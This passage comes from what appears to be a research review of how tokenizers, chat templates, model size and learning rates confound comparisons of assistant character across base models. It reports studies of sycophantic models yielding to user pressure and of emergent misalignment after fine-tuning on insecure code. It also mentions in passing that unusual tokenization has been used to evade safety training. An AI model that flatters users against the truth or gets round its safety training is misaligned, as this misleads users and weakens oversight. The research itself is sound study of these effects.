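| Christian and colleagues, public models | Instruct | Gemma mostly 27B, Llama mostly 8B | Varied by developer | Varied by developer |
| Christian and colleagues, own runs | Instruct | 2B and 3B | Same | Same |
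| Maiya and colleagues | Instruct | 4B, 7B and 8B | Same | Partly written by each student |
| Bhatia and colleagues | Base | 3B, 4B and two 8B | Same method and number of passes | Same |

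## Tokenizers and chat templates

In most of the controlled comparisons above, the models trained on the same text but in different forms. Base models differ in tokenizer and often in chat template, so one dataset can produce token sequences that differ between models in length, emphasis and sometimes content.

### One response under two tokenizers

*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes many small ways in which tokenizers differ. One tokenizer stores "dogs" as a single token and another as "dog" plus "s". Some group digits in threes, and others split them one by one. Tokenizers occasionally lose part of the text. T5's cannot represent curly braces, so any code in the instruction data that Itzhak and colleagues used would have reached T5 without them.

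The choice of tokenizer affects how much text a given number of tokens covers. In a mixture of five languages, 100 billion tokens cover about 471 gigabytes of text with Gemma 2's tokenizer, 278 with the Comma tokenizer, and 100 with ByT5's, which uses one token per byte.

Suppose a response takes 900 tokens under base A's tokenizer and 1,150 under base B's, and the trainer sets a limit of 1,024 tokens, which for simplicity applies only to the response. A trains on the whole response, but B loses the last 126 tokens (11%) and the marker that ends the reply. Assistants often put caveats, advice to consult a professional and offers of further help at the end, so the missing text may matter more for character than its length suggests. If the trainer discards over-long examples instead of cutting them, B does not train on this response, and A's training set contains more long answers than B's.

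The limit can matter again in reinforcement learning. Trainers usually cap the length of the answers a model generates, and reward models give unpredictable scores to answers that stop halfway. The remedy Lambert describes is to score only finished answers and penalise the rest. If both models write the response above under a cap of 1,024 tokens, A's gets a score and B's gets a penalty. B could become terser than A for this reason alone.

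The tokenizer also affects how much each example counts. If the trainer averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch, an example's weight is its share of those tokens:

weight of example i = nᵢ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_B).

If the long response is in a batch with a short one that takes 300 tokens under both tokenizers, the short one has 25% of the weight for A (300 of 1,200) and 21% for B (300 of 1,450), or 23% if the limit cuts B's long response to 1,024. The weights differ because B's tokenizer lengthens only the long response. If it lengthened every response by the same 28%, the weights would not change. If one tokenizer uses extra tokens for code or Turkish but not for English conversation, its base will learn more from the code or Turkish and less from the conversation.

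A trainer can avoid this by averaging within each response first, so that every example counts equally. In reinforcement learning, however, dividing by length strengthens the push towards short correct answers and weakens the push away from long wrong ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyse this effect in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and find the division in GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, and in all five open-source implementations of PPO that they list. Because length is measured in tokens, the same wrong answer would meet a 22% weaker correction in B, where it takes 1,150 tokens, than in A, where it takes 900.

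### Log-probabilities in preference training

DPO works with the log-probability of a whole response, which is a sum over its tokens:

log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

For each pair, it computes a margin m from the preferred response y₊ and the rejected response y₋:

m = β · {[log π(y₊) − log π_ref(y₊)] − [log π(y₋) − log π_ref(y₋)]}.

The size of the next update on that pair is proportional to 1 / (1 + eᵐ), so updates shrink as the margin grows.

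Splitting a text into more tokens need not change its total probability, because the token probabilities multiply to give the total. But the totals may change at different speeds during training. If training has raised the log-probability of every token in the preferred response by 0.01 and left the rejected response unchanged, the preferred response's total log-probability has risen by 9 for A and by 11.5 for B, which uses more tokens. With β at 0.1, the margins are 0.9 and 1.15, and B's next update on this pair is about 17% weaker. Real training does not change every token equally, so the 17% figure illustrates only the direction of the effect.

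Some variants of DPO, such as SimPO, average the log-probabilities instead of summing them, so the tokenizer directly affects the loss. Suppose both models give the preferred response a total of −900 and the rejected one −630, and the rejected response takes 600 tokens under either tokenizer. If the preferred response takes 900 tokens under A's tokenizer and about 1,150 under B's, A's averages are −1.00 and −1.05, a gap of 0.05, while B's are −0.78 and −1.05, a gap of 0.27. B's loss is therefore lower, as though it had already learned most of the preference, even though both models assign the same total log-probability to each response.

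Even the totals may not be comparable across tokenizers. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) estimates how a model's outputs change when the vocabulary gives a string its own token, and finds that the effect grows over training. Christian and colleagues avoid the problem by using only words that are single tokens in both vocabularies, but this cannot work for full-length responses.

### Experiments that change only the tokenizer

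A tokenizer could therefore affect character through shared post-training. Experiments are needed to determine whether the effect is noticeable, and most existing ones measure something else.

Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen base models that differ only in their tokenizers, which come from well-known models such as GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. Each model has about a billion parameters besides its embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens. A token shared by two vocabularies started with the same random embedding in both models. The team gave every model the same number of tokens, about 100 billion, rather than the same text, so a model with a more efficient tokenizer was trained on more text. A check on four models trained on equal amounts of text showed that the amount affected accuracy on ordinary questions but did not explain the main results.

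Those results concern robustness. Native speakers of five languages altered simple multiple-choice questions with typos, missing accents, text typed on the wrong keyboard and decorative Unicode letters. Losses are given as a fraction of original accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% correct is a loss of 0.25. Average losses ranged from 0.17 to 0.27. The models with the Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 tokenizers all lost 0.26, which is mildly reassuring, since cross-base studies of character rely heavily on those three families. But the three models differed on some alterations, such as changed accents in languages other than English, where the model with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer lost 0.55 and the other two lost 0.42.

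None of this measures character. The models are base models answering multiple-choice questions, and Altıntaş and colleagues leave instruction following to future work. But if a test of character uses misspelt or oddly formatted prompts, some of the difference between two assistants may come from how well their tokenizers handle those prompts. Altıntaş and colleagues also cite work in which researchers evaded a model's safety training by splitting the same text into tokens in an unusual way. So whether a model refuses can depend on the token sequence as well as on the words. But changing how one model's input is split is different from training two models with different tokenizers.

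Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) ran a much larger study, *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, with 123 models and 54 tokenizers. In the main comparison, the models had 1.27 billion parameters and trained on 9.2 billion tokens covering 31 languages, with everything but the tokenizer fixed. The main measure was bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to predict each byte of a text. It can be compared across tokenizers because they all share the same unit.

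The spread between tokenizers exceeded the variation between seeds in all 31 languages, though this comparison is approximate because the study estimated seed variation from repeated runs with only five of the tokenizers. The spread tended to be larger for languages with less training data (a rank correlation of −0.52 between spread and share of the data). Sixteen of the 54 tokenizers came first in at least one language. The study did not measure character, but its results suggest that a cross-base comparison in Bengali is more exposed to tokenizer effects than one in German.

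*Beyond Text Compression* (Lotz, Lopes and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest thing to a tokenizer-only test of character, though it is a small part of the study. The researchers trained models with six tokenizers at two sizes, about 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters, on the same English web text. Their tests included CrowS-Pairs, which measures the percentage of sentence pairs in which a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model favors true answers over common misconceptions.

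| Tokenizer | CrowS-Pairs, 350M | CrowS-Pairs, 2.7B | TruthfulQA, 350M | TruthfulQA, 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 63.9 | 67.1 | 38.5 | 36.0 |
| GPT-2 | 63.1 | 67.1 | 40.7 | 34.1 |
| GPT-NeoX | 62.4 | 66.9 | 37.4 | 34.0 |
| Falcon | 62.6 | 68.5 | 39.1 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 (Tiktoken) | 59.3 | 62.5 | 39.5 | 37.3 |
| Aya 23 | 63.0 | 68.0 | 40.2 | 35.5 |

The TruthfulQA scores look like noise, since the model with GPT-2's tokenizer ranks first at the small size and second to last at the large one. But on CrowS-Pairs, the model with GPT-4's tokenizer, on which Llama 3's is based, has the lowest stereotype score at both sizes, by 3.1 and 4.4 points. Lotz and colleagues conclude that tokenizer choice has a negligible effect on English tasks overall, and with only one model per tokenizer and size, this could be a chance exception. It could also be an artefact of scoring. The test compares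 the probabilities of two sentences that differ in the words for a social group, and a tokenizer that splits those words differently may shift the probabilities without changing what the model would say. Larger vocabularies also add parameters, so the models were not quite the same size.

No study seems to have applied the same post-training to models that differ only in their tokenizers and then compared the assistants' character. Altıntaş and colleagues have released their models, so the experiment is feasible, though only at a billion parameters. For now, the size of the tokenizer confound is unknown. The English results suggest that it is probably small for ordinary English prose, and the arithmetic above suggests that truncation is the part most worth checking.

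### Default messages and unfamiliar markers

A chat template adds text to the prompt that the trainer may never look at. The usual tools store the template with the tokenizer, as Lambert explains, and a standard function applies it to a list of messages. A researcher can therefore run the same line of code on two models and send them different prompts if their templates differ.

An appendix to *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives an example of how chat templates differ. The template for LLaDA-8B only wraps the user's message in markers. The one for Dream-7B also inserts a system message that describes the model as a helpful assistant, and it does so for both the base and the instruct versions.

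A system message is an instruction about character. Lambert's example tells the model to be a friendly chatbot that always answers in the style of a pirate. "You are a helpful assistant" is blander, but a default system message could also name a persona or the company that made the model. If one base model's training examples all begin with such a message and another's do not, the first model may learn to associate its new behaviour with the message. Its character could then change when somebody evaluates it without the message, while the other model's stays the same.

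Templates can differ even within one model family. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) trained four sizes of one family as sellers. With thinking mode off, the templates for the two larger sizes still add an empty thinking section before the reply, but those for the two smaller sizes do not. The opening of the reply therefore takes 14 tokens for the larger models and 10 for the smaller ones.

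Chat markers are often special tokens that don't appear in ordinary text, so a base model may have had little or no training on them. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes giving these markers random embeddings before pretraining and leaving them unchanged until mid-training. This caused no serious problems in the smaller model, XS.2. In the larger one, M.1, the mismatch between the random and trained embeddings caused spikes in the updates, and some of the model's specialised subnetworks went dead.

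The developers fixed this by starting each marker from the average of the embeddings of the ordinary tokens that spell it, then training only the network's input and output layers for 100 steps before unfreezing the rest. The problem appeared during mid-training, and they fixed it then, before anyone outside would have seen the models. But a researcher who adds new markers to several base models for SFT faces the same risk, and the Laguna case shows that it can affect one model but not its sibling. LoRA may make the problem worse, because an untrained marker keeps its random starting values throughout fine-tuning unless the trainer includes the embeddings.

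### How base models respond to a template

Liu and colleagues tested how much six base models depend on a template to answer questions. They gave each model 500 mathematics questions, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each output answered the question or merely continued the text. With no template, the three Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, so the team called it a nearly pure base model. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with a template describing a conversation between a user and an assistant.

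The team then tried three formats on two of the Qwen models and averaged the scores over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Format | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No template | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen's own chat markers | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Description of a conversation, with tags for reasoning and answer | 7.9 | 0.0 |

Anyone comparing the 7-billion-parameter model with a Llama model under the last format would conclude that it could not do mathematics. Liu and colleagues suspect that its developers trained it on questions followed directly by their answers.

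Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) report the opposite problem in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when they gave it prompts in its family's chat format. They conclude that the base model cannot parse the markers, and that the chat format is a product of post-training rather than a property of the underlying weights.

The two findings are compatible, because a base can have had plenty of training on answering questions in plain text and almost none on the special tokens of a chat template. But the general conclusion goes too far, since Liu and colleagues' Qwen bases still scored 24 and 27 with chat markers around the question. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also report the gibberish for only one small model and don't say how often it occurred. Together, the two studies show that researchers can't predict from the family name how a base will react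 to a template, so they have to test each checkpoint.

Because of the gibberish, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen made a compromise that is common in this kind of work. To see what post-training had changed, they gave the base model plain prompts and the instruct model chat-formatted ones. When asked open-ended questions about its interests, the instruct model used the word "philosophy" in 34% of its answers, compared with under 9% for the base model. They acknowledge that this comparison mixes the effects of post-training and prompt format.

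Format can affect a model's character even when the weights are fixed. *As a Language Model* (2026) tests both base and instruct models with and without the chat template. According to its full title, the template switches the model's "self-referential voice", and steering the model's internal activations reproduces the change. It also cites Cuconasu and colleagues (2024), who found that the template changes how far models trust documents supplied with a question. The template can also affect skills. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), applying each model's own chat template lowered accuracy on mathematics questions for all six models tested, usually by a lot, even though the prompt's content was unchanged.

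This complicates the earlier formula for preference training, because a reply's starting probability depends on the whole prompt, including the template. If base A flatters more than base B in one template, shared training may preserve that gap, even though it might have been smaller or reversed in another template.

### Does post-training remove the difference?

An unfamiliar template may matter only at the start of training. In Lambert's introductory SFT exercise, a small OLMo 2 base model at first rambles, repeats the prompt and writes malformed role markers, but after a few hundred steps it answers concisely and stops. Liu and colleagues found something similar in reinforcement learning, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's scores under the three formats started far apart but all reached about 40% after training on suitable questions.

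Under the conversation format, which fits this model badly, narrow sets of questions left its performance at a lower level. Under Qwen's own template, a set of grade-school problems produced the best final score. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the difference between rebuilding an ability that the template had disrupted and reinforcing one that was still there. The same post-training recipe can therefore mostly repair existing abilities in one base model and mostly teach new behaviour in another.

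There is also less reason to expect convergence in character than in mathematics. Training rewards correct answers under every template, so all the runs move toward the same behavior. An ordinary recipe neither rewards nor penalizes most character traits, so it gives the runs no similar reason to converge on them. Nobody appears to have repeated Liu and colleagues' experiment with a trait such as sycophancy as the outcome.

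### Choosing a format for several bases

The most common choice is to give each model its native template. The seller study defends this well. Applying the larger models' template to the smaller ones would make them start every reply after a pattern that was absent from their training, which the study calls "a larger and less predictable intervention than the difference it removes". *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026), which trains a student model on a teacher from a different family, also formats the conversation with each model's own template. It uses explicit rules to match the tokens that end a response, because these differ between families. End tokens also matter in evaluation. If the software does not recognise a model's end token, the model may continue past its answer, and a judge will score the extra text as part of the model's manner.

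When each model uses its native template, the text the template adds, including default system messages and empty thinking sections, can differ between models. This was acceptable in the seller study because it compared each model with an earlier version of itself under the same template, so the template's effect cancelled out. That effect does not cancel out in a comparison between bases. Giving every model the same explicit system message solves part of the problem. A native template may also mean little for a true base model. For example, Qwen3-1.7B-Base has its family's template but apparently cannot interpret it.

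Using the same chat template for all the bases makes the wording identical, which suits a study that trains every model from its base checkpoint. But the bases may differ in their familiarity with the template's markers, which may be well-trained single tokens for one base, untrained tokens for another and strings of ordinary fragments for a third. The trainer can add new markers to every vocabulary so that they are equally new to all the models, and initialise their embeddings from averages as the Laguna developers did. This equalises exposure to the markers but not to conversations in general, and models may still differ in how easily they learn new tokens.

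Plain role labels, such as "User:" and "Assistant:", avoid special tokens, so every base can read them and no embedding starts from random values. But a readable format can still work for one base and fail badly on another. The format that reduced Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score to zero used plain labels, though it also required tags around the reasoning and the answer, so the labels may not be the cause. Plain labels also bring in whatever each base has learned from pretraining text about how an "assistant" talks. Researchers can count this as part of pretraining's share or exclude it, but should say which. Because the labels are ordinary text, they can also occur inside a reply, which makes it less certain where the reply ends.

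Since each option leaves something different uncontrolled, the most useful check is to score the finished assistants under more than one format. If A is more sycophantic than B with both native templates and plain labels, the testing format is unlikely to explain the difference. This check requires no new training, but it cannot rule out an effect of the training format, which would take a second set of training runs.

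## Model size and training settings tuned for each base

Two bases that receive the training data in the same format can still learn different amounts from it if they differ in size or if the settings suit one better than the other. Researchers can pick bases of the same size and tune the settings for each, but neither step alone makes the comparison fair.

### What a parameter count leaves out

A model's advertised size includes its embeddings, so it depends partly on the tokenizer. Llama-3.2-1B has about 1.24 billion parameters, but *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) lists only 973 million, which is the total without the embedding table. The table holds the other 263 million, 2,048 for each of 128,256 tokens. The same network would have 1.10 billion parameters with the 64,256-token vocabulary of the smallest K2-Horizon model,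 and 1.49 billion with the 250,624-token vocabulary of a larger one. Embeddings are a smaller share of big models, about 11% of Qwen3-14B and 5% of Qwen3-32B.

Size is also harder to compare for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that a Qwen3 model with 30.5 billion parameters, 3.3 billion of them active at a time, responds to fine-tuning like an ordinary model of about 8.5 billion. Across the three mixture-of-experts models they tested, the geometric mean of the total and active sizes best predicted this equivalent size. Results in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), which tests whether models can judge the values expressed in a text, fit this rule quite well. An ordinary Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters scored 66.8%. A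 model with 122 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, counts as about 35 billion under the rule and scored 66.1%. One with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, counts as about 10 billion and scored 63.8%.

Models of about the same size can also have had very different amounts of pretraining. Llama-2-7B was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens and Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025, *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*). A well-known rule for compute-efficient training is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. Llama-2-7B had 13 times that amount, and Llama-3-8B had more than 90 times.

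Matching bases by capability instead of size has a different drawback. If one corpus contains more medical text, the resulting model might catch more false medical claims and so agree with fewer of them. A comparison restricted to equally knowledgeable models would remove this effect of pretraining data on sycophancy.

### Sycophancy and misalignment across sizes

In early work recounted in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeat a user's preferred answer, which suggested that sycophancy gets worse with size. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) found the opposite with a different kind of test in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*. They told each model to defend an assigned side on 100 debate topics while a simulated user repeatedly disagreed without giving reasons. In two other tests, the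 user pressed the model to accept a stereotype or a false premise. GPT-4o judged when the model gave way. The scores below are roughly how many turns, out of five, each model held out.

| Assistant | Debate | Stereotypes | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.93 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.65 | 1.14 | 2.31 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.90 | 1.32 | 2.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.44 | 0.85 | 1.45 |
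| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.85 | 1.39 | 1.90 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.25 | 2.36 | 1.86 |

Gemma-2-9B held out 2.4 turns longer than Qwen2.5-7B in the debates, but this gap may reflect size rather than family, because Qwen's own 14-billion-parameter model held out 2.8 turns longer than Qwen2.5-7B. On the stereotype test, size cannot explain Gemma-2-9B's lead, because it did better than even the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Even a gap between models of 7 and 9 billion parameters therefore needs checking against a size trend from the same test.

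Size may also change the effect of post-training. Hong and colleagues also ran the debates on base models, using a long prompt with examples to make them converse. When a model took its assigned side in its first reply, they recorded how often it kept to that side in its second. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen base did so 71% of the time, and the assistant made from it did so only 15% of the time. For the 14-billion-parameter models, the figures were 100% and 98%. For Llama, the rate fell from 94% to 45% at 8 billion parameters and barely changed at 70 billion. The base models had more help from their prompts, which may exaggerate the falls. Still, a study that applied similar post-training to a 7-billion-parameter base and a 14-billion-parameter base could find a large difference in sycophancy that had little to do with their corpora.

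Comparing sizes within one family removes much of the variation between developers. Contreras points out that the sizes in a family share training data and post-training recipes, so they are not independent samples in a survey of many models. This sharing is useful for studying size. However, developers can adjust the settings for each size, and the two Llama assistants in the table come from different releases.

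Other tests of sycophancy show no consistent trend with size. *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025), which uses science questions, finds no clear link: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was less sycophantic than a 72-billion-parameter one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted better than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SyPS* (2026) measures how strongly social cues in a prompt shift a model's answers. Sensitivity varied widely among models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, although the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, was the least sensitive. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.96 between sycophancy and the logarithm of size in small models that read images. However, the p-value implies only six models, and they came from several families, so size is confounded with family.

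*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) comes closer to a cross-base experiment because it fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on the same data. It studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model harmful on unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 neutral sentence openings. They compared the two copies' alignment scores on a 10-point scale to subtract any harm that ordinary fine-tuning does. The difference in scores correlated with model size at 0.67 when they included GPT-4o, whose size they took from an outside estimate.

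The gap also grew with model size within families. Qwen3-4B showed almost no gap, while Qwen3-235B showed gaps of 1.0 and 1.2 points in two runs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also showed almost none, while Llama-3.1-70B showed gaps of 1.0 and 2.1 points, though only the 2.1-point gap was statistically significant. Models above 200 billion parameters account for most of the correlation between size and gap. Schreiber and Goldstein also used rules of thumb to set the learning rate separately for each model, so it may have varied along with size.

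### A different character or a weaker grasp of the test

In a debate, a small model may give in because it tends to please the user or because it loses track of an instruction from several turns earlier. Hong and colleagues' prompts offer some evidence on this. When they told the models to reason in the third person as Andrew, Qwen2.5-7B's debate score rose from 0.83 to 4.02, and its gap with the 72-billion-parameter model shrank from 4.1 turns to 0.9. Most of the apparent difference in sycophancy therefore depended on how the instructions were worded, although the larger model was already near the maximum of five and had little room to improve. With stereotypes, where no Qwen model was near the maximum, combining the Andrew prompt with an instruction not to be sycophantic raised both scores by about 0.8 and left the gap at 0.6, which makes that gap more likely to reflect a real difference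 in behaviour.

Better understanding can also raise measured sycophancy. A model can repeat a user's preferred answer only if it infers what that answer is, which may partly explain why Perez and colleagues found the opposite trend.

Questionnaires are particularly vulnerable to confounding by model size. In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) gave a 44-item personality questionnaire to Qwen2.5 models of every size, collecting 11,000 responses per model. Agreeableness and conscientiousness rose with size. The models answered as people with various names and titles, so the scores partly reflect how each model plays a role. There is also a simpler explanation, which depends on how such questionnaires work.

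Some items run forwards ("I worry about things" for neuroticism) and others in reverse ("I keep my cool"). *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* uses this to separate a model's trait from its response bias, meaning a tendency to choose high or low answers whatever the item asks. On a scale with midpoint m, let F be the average answer to forward items and R the average answer to reverse items, before any reversal of the scoring. Then

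trait = m + ½(F − R), and bias = ½(F + R) − m.

A model that answers 4 to everything on a five-point scale has a bias of 1 and a trait score of 3, the midpoint. If the questionnaire had only forward items, the same model would score 4 and appear to have the trait.

Across 56 assistants, bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. A small model whose answers don't depend on the items will score near the middle of a balanced questionnaire, while a larger model's answers can reflect traits that post-training encouraged, such as agreeableness. The rise that Schelb and colleagues found could therefore come from larger models reading the items better, even if post-training gave every size the same character.

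However, a model's size is a poor guide to whether its answers depend on the items' content. Among the 46 open models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, the correlation between the strength of the bias and the logarithm of size was only −0.14 to −0.25, depending on the trait, and never statistically significant. Five models each gave the same answer to every item. Two were 1-billion-parameter models from the Llama and Gemma families, but one had 8 billion parameters and another had 30 billion.

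*Value Portrait* (2025) asked 44 models how closely various replies to real requests for advice matched their own thoughts, and used the ratings to score ten values, such as benevolence and power. Within a family, larger models had more distinct priorities, while smaller ones had similar scores on all ten values. The small models might be neutral, but a model that always picked the first option would also get a flat profile, because the researchers averaged each model's answers over prompts that listed the options in both orders.

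*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* offers more direct evidence that comprehension matters. The smaller Qwen3.5 models often failed to detect that a text violated a value. At 2 billion parameters, accuracy was 70 percentage points lower on violations than on acceptable texts, and at 397 billion it was still 41 points lower. A model that misses a violation will not object to it, and a judge may score the lack of objection as permissiveness.

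Whether this is a measurement error depends on the study's purpose. A user whose false belief goes uncorrected is misled whether or not the assistant recognised the falsehood. But a claim that pretraining gave one base a stronger tendency to please users needs evidence that both assistants recognised it. In *Sycophancy under Pressure*, models that answered more questions correctly without pressure also tended to resist pressure better. To control for this, researchers can first ask every question neutrally, then compare the assistants only on the questions they all answer correctly. This leaves fewer and easier questions, but it prevents differences in knowledge from being mistaken for differences in character.

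### Why one learning rate affects bases differently

Springer and colleagues show that the same learning rate can affect models differently depending on how long they were pretrained. They pretrained small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of the same web corpus, then fine-tuned them on tasks such as mathematics, code and question answering. At any given learning rate, the more text a model was pretrained on, the more fine-tuning damaged its predictions of ordinary web text. At high learning rates, models with very long pretraining sometimes did worse on the new task as well. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights also damaged the longer-trained models more, so they seem to be more sensitive to changes of any kind.

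The effect also appeared in a public model. After fine-tuning, OLMo-1B followed instructions up to 3% worse if the team started from the 3-trillion-token checkpoint instead of the 2.3-trillion-token one, even though the later checkpoint was the better base. The team tuned the learning rate for each checkpoint in this experiment, so tuning did not fully solve the problem. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

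Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, explain the sensitivity in terms of curvature. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, the loss on pretraining text rises by approximately

½ · ‖Δ‖² · κ,

where ‖Δ‖ is the distance moved and κ is the curvature, which measures how steeply the loss climbs in that direction. A base with twice the curvature loses twice as much when it moves the same distance. The formula holds only for small moves.

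Curvature depends on the training method as well as the data. Watts and colleagues pretrained pairs of models on the same data, one with a standard optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) and the other with an optimiser designed to find flatter solutions. They then fine-tuned a pair of 60-million-parameter models on the same code until both fitted it equally well. The loss on pretraining text rose by about 0.5 for the standard model and 0.1 for the flatter one.

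Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the sensitivity comes mainly from lowering the learning rate during pretraining, which leaves the weights in a region of higher curvature. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* likewise finds that lowering the rate improves the base model's scores but makes it less adaptable. Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero for every model in their controlled runs, so the presence or absence of decay cannot explain the differences between those models. But longer runs also spent more steps at low rates, so the effects of token count and schedule are hard to separate.

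All these experiments measured skills and prediction, not character. If a base's tendencies are as fragile as its skills, a fixed recipe could erase more of them in Llama-3-8B than in Llama-2-7B, and researchers comparing the two might attribute the difference to the content of their pretraining corpora.

### How the best learning rate varies with size

O'Neill and colleagues tested how much tuning different bases need. They fine-tuned six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and three Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion, on four datasets from business customers. Each run made one pass through 5,000 examples. They varied the learning rate and batch size, mostly using LoRA with rank 64, and planned 1,008 runs in total.

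The best LoRA learning rate was about 0.001 at every size and in both families. Using that rate everywhere, instead of the best rate for each combination of model, data and batch size, raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats. (An increase of 0.01 nats means the probability of each correct token falls by about 1% on average.) Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, worked best near 0.00003. A rule fitted to one family predicted good rates for the other. So for SFT with LoRA, sharing a good learning rate across bases may raise the loss very little.

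The upper limit on the learning rate varied more. At 0.003, only three times the best rate, the larger models became unstable first. Llama-3.1-8B failed to improve on its untrained state in all 16 combinations of data and batch size at that rate. A team that chose 0.003 using a 1-billion-parameter model might get a working assistant from one base and a broken one from another.

The learning rate schedule also matters when the rate is near its upper limit. Lowering the rate during the run, as is usual, made little difference for Qwen3-8B at 0.0003. At 0.003, runs with a constant rate ended with a loss 1.7 to 5.0 nats higher than at their best checkpoint.

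These results come from SFT on narrow business tasks, and O'Neill and colleagues judged the learning rates by loss. Two bases can have the same optimal learning rate for fitting customer-service replies and still change in manner by different amounts at that rate.

### What a settings search selects

When researchers tune each base separately, the score they use to choose the final run also affects how much character that run instils. Itzhak and colleagues, for example, chose their LoRA settings by accuracy on a knowledge test. This method could mislead in a study like that of Maiya and colleagues, where the misaligned persona lowered Llama's science score much more than Qwen's. Choosing settings by science accuracy would favour weaker persona training for both models, especially Llama. Llama might then seem resistant to the persona because the researchers had rejected the runs in which it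 learned the persona.

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at the default learning rate and at 3% of it. The lower rate kept 97.7% of the task performance and removed 76.5% of the misalignment. Someone choosing between these settings by task score would see little difference, even though the resulting assistants differed greatly in character.

The point in training at which models are compared also matters. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code task after 8 of 40 steps and was not yet significantly misaligned, but it became so with further training. Qwen3-235B learned 97% of the task before misalignment appeared. With another seed the order was reversed, with DeepSeek at 100% and Qwen at 75%. Stopping both models at the same task performance could therefore make either one look worse, depending on the seed.

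When the training data bear directly on the trait, learning the task is harder to separate from acquiring the trait. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average when they had learned only 39% of the task. No checkpoint kept 90% of the task performance and avoided misalignment.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), sycophancy also increased with the number of preference pairs used for DPO, and roughly tracked how well the model learned the DPO objective. Matching the sycophancy of a fully trained checkpoint took at least 75,000 pairs, less than 30% of the full dataset. A base that learns the objective faster would probably become sycophantic sooner, so a researcher who trained two bases on 20,000 pairs might mistake a difference in learning speed for one in character.

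### Four ways to equalise training

Researchers can equalise the settings, the effort spent on tuning, the fit to the training data or the amount of change from the starting checkpoint. The rules hold different things constant:

| Rule | Held constant | Free to differ | Bias it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings | Data, steps and learning rate | How well the settings suit each base | A poorly matched base looks weak or unstable |
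| Equal search budget | Number of trial runs and the selection score | The settings each base ends up with | The selection score favours weaker or stronger character training for some bases |
| Matched validation loss | Fit to unseen examples of the post-training data | Amount of training and drift from the start | Slow learners get more training |
| Matched distance | Amount of change from the starting checkpoint | How much each base has learned | Differences from before training tend to survive |

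Fixed settings are the simplest to apply. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) uses a single configuration to fine-tune three assistants with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. O'Neill and colleagues' findings make this choice easier to defend for LoRA, as long as the learning rate is well below every base's stability limit.

An equal search budget is fair only if the range of settings includes a good option for every base. Springer and colleagues describe how the outcome of tuning can depend on a base's pretraining length. If the best learning rate falls quickly as pretraining gets longer, tuning can preserve performance on both the new task and old skills. If it falls slowly, performance on the new task improves while old skills deteriorate, and a search scored only on the new task will miss the damage. The number of trials also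 matters, because the best of 20 noisy runs will usually score higher than the best of five.

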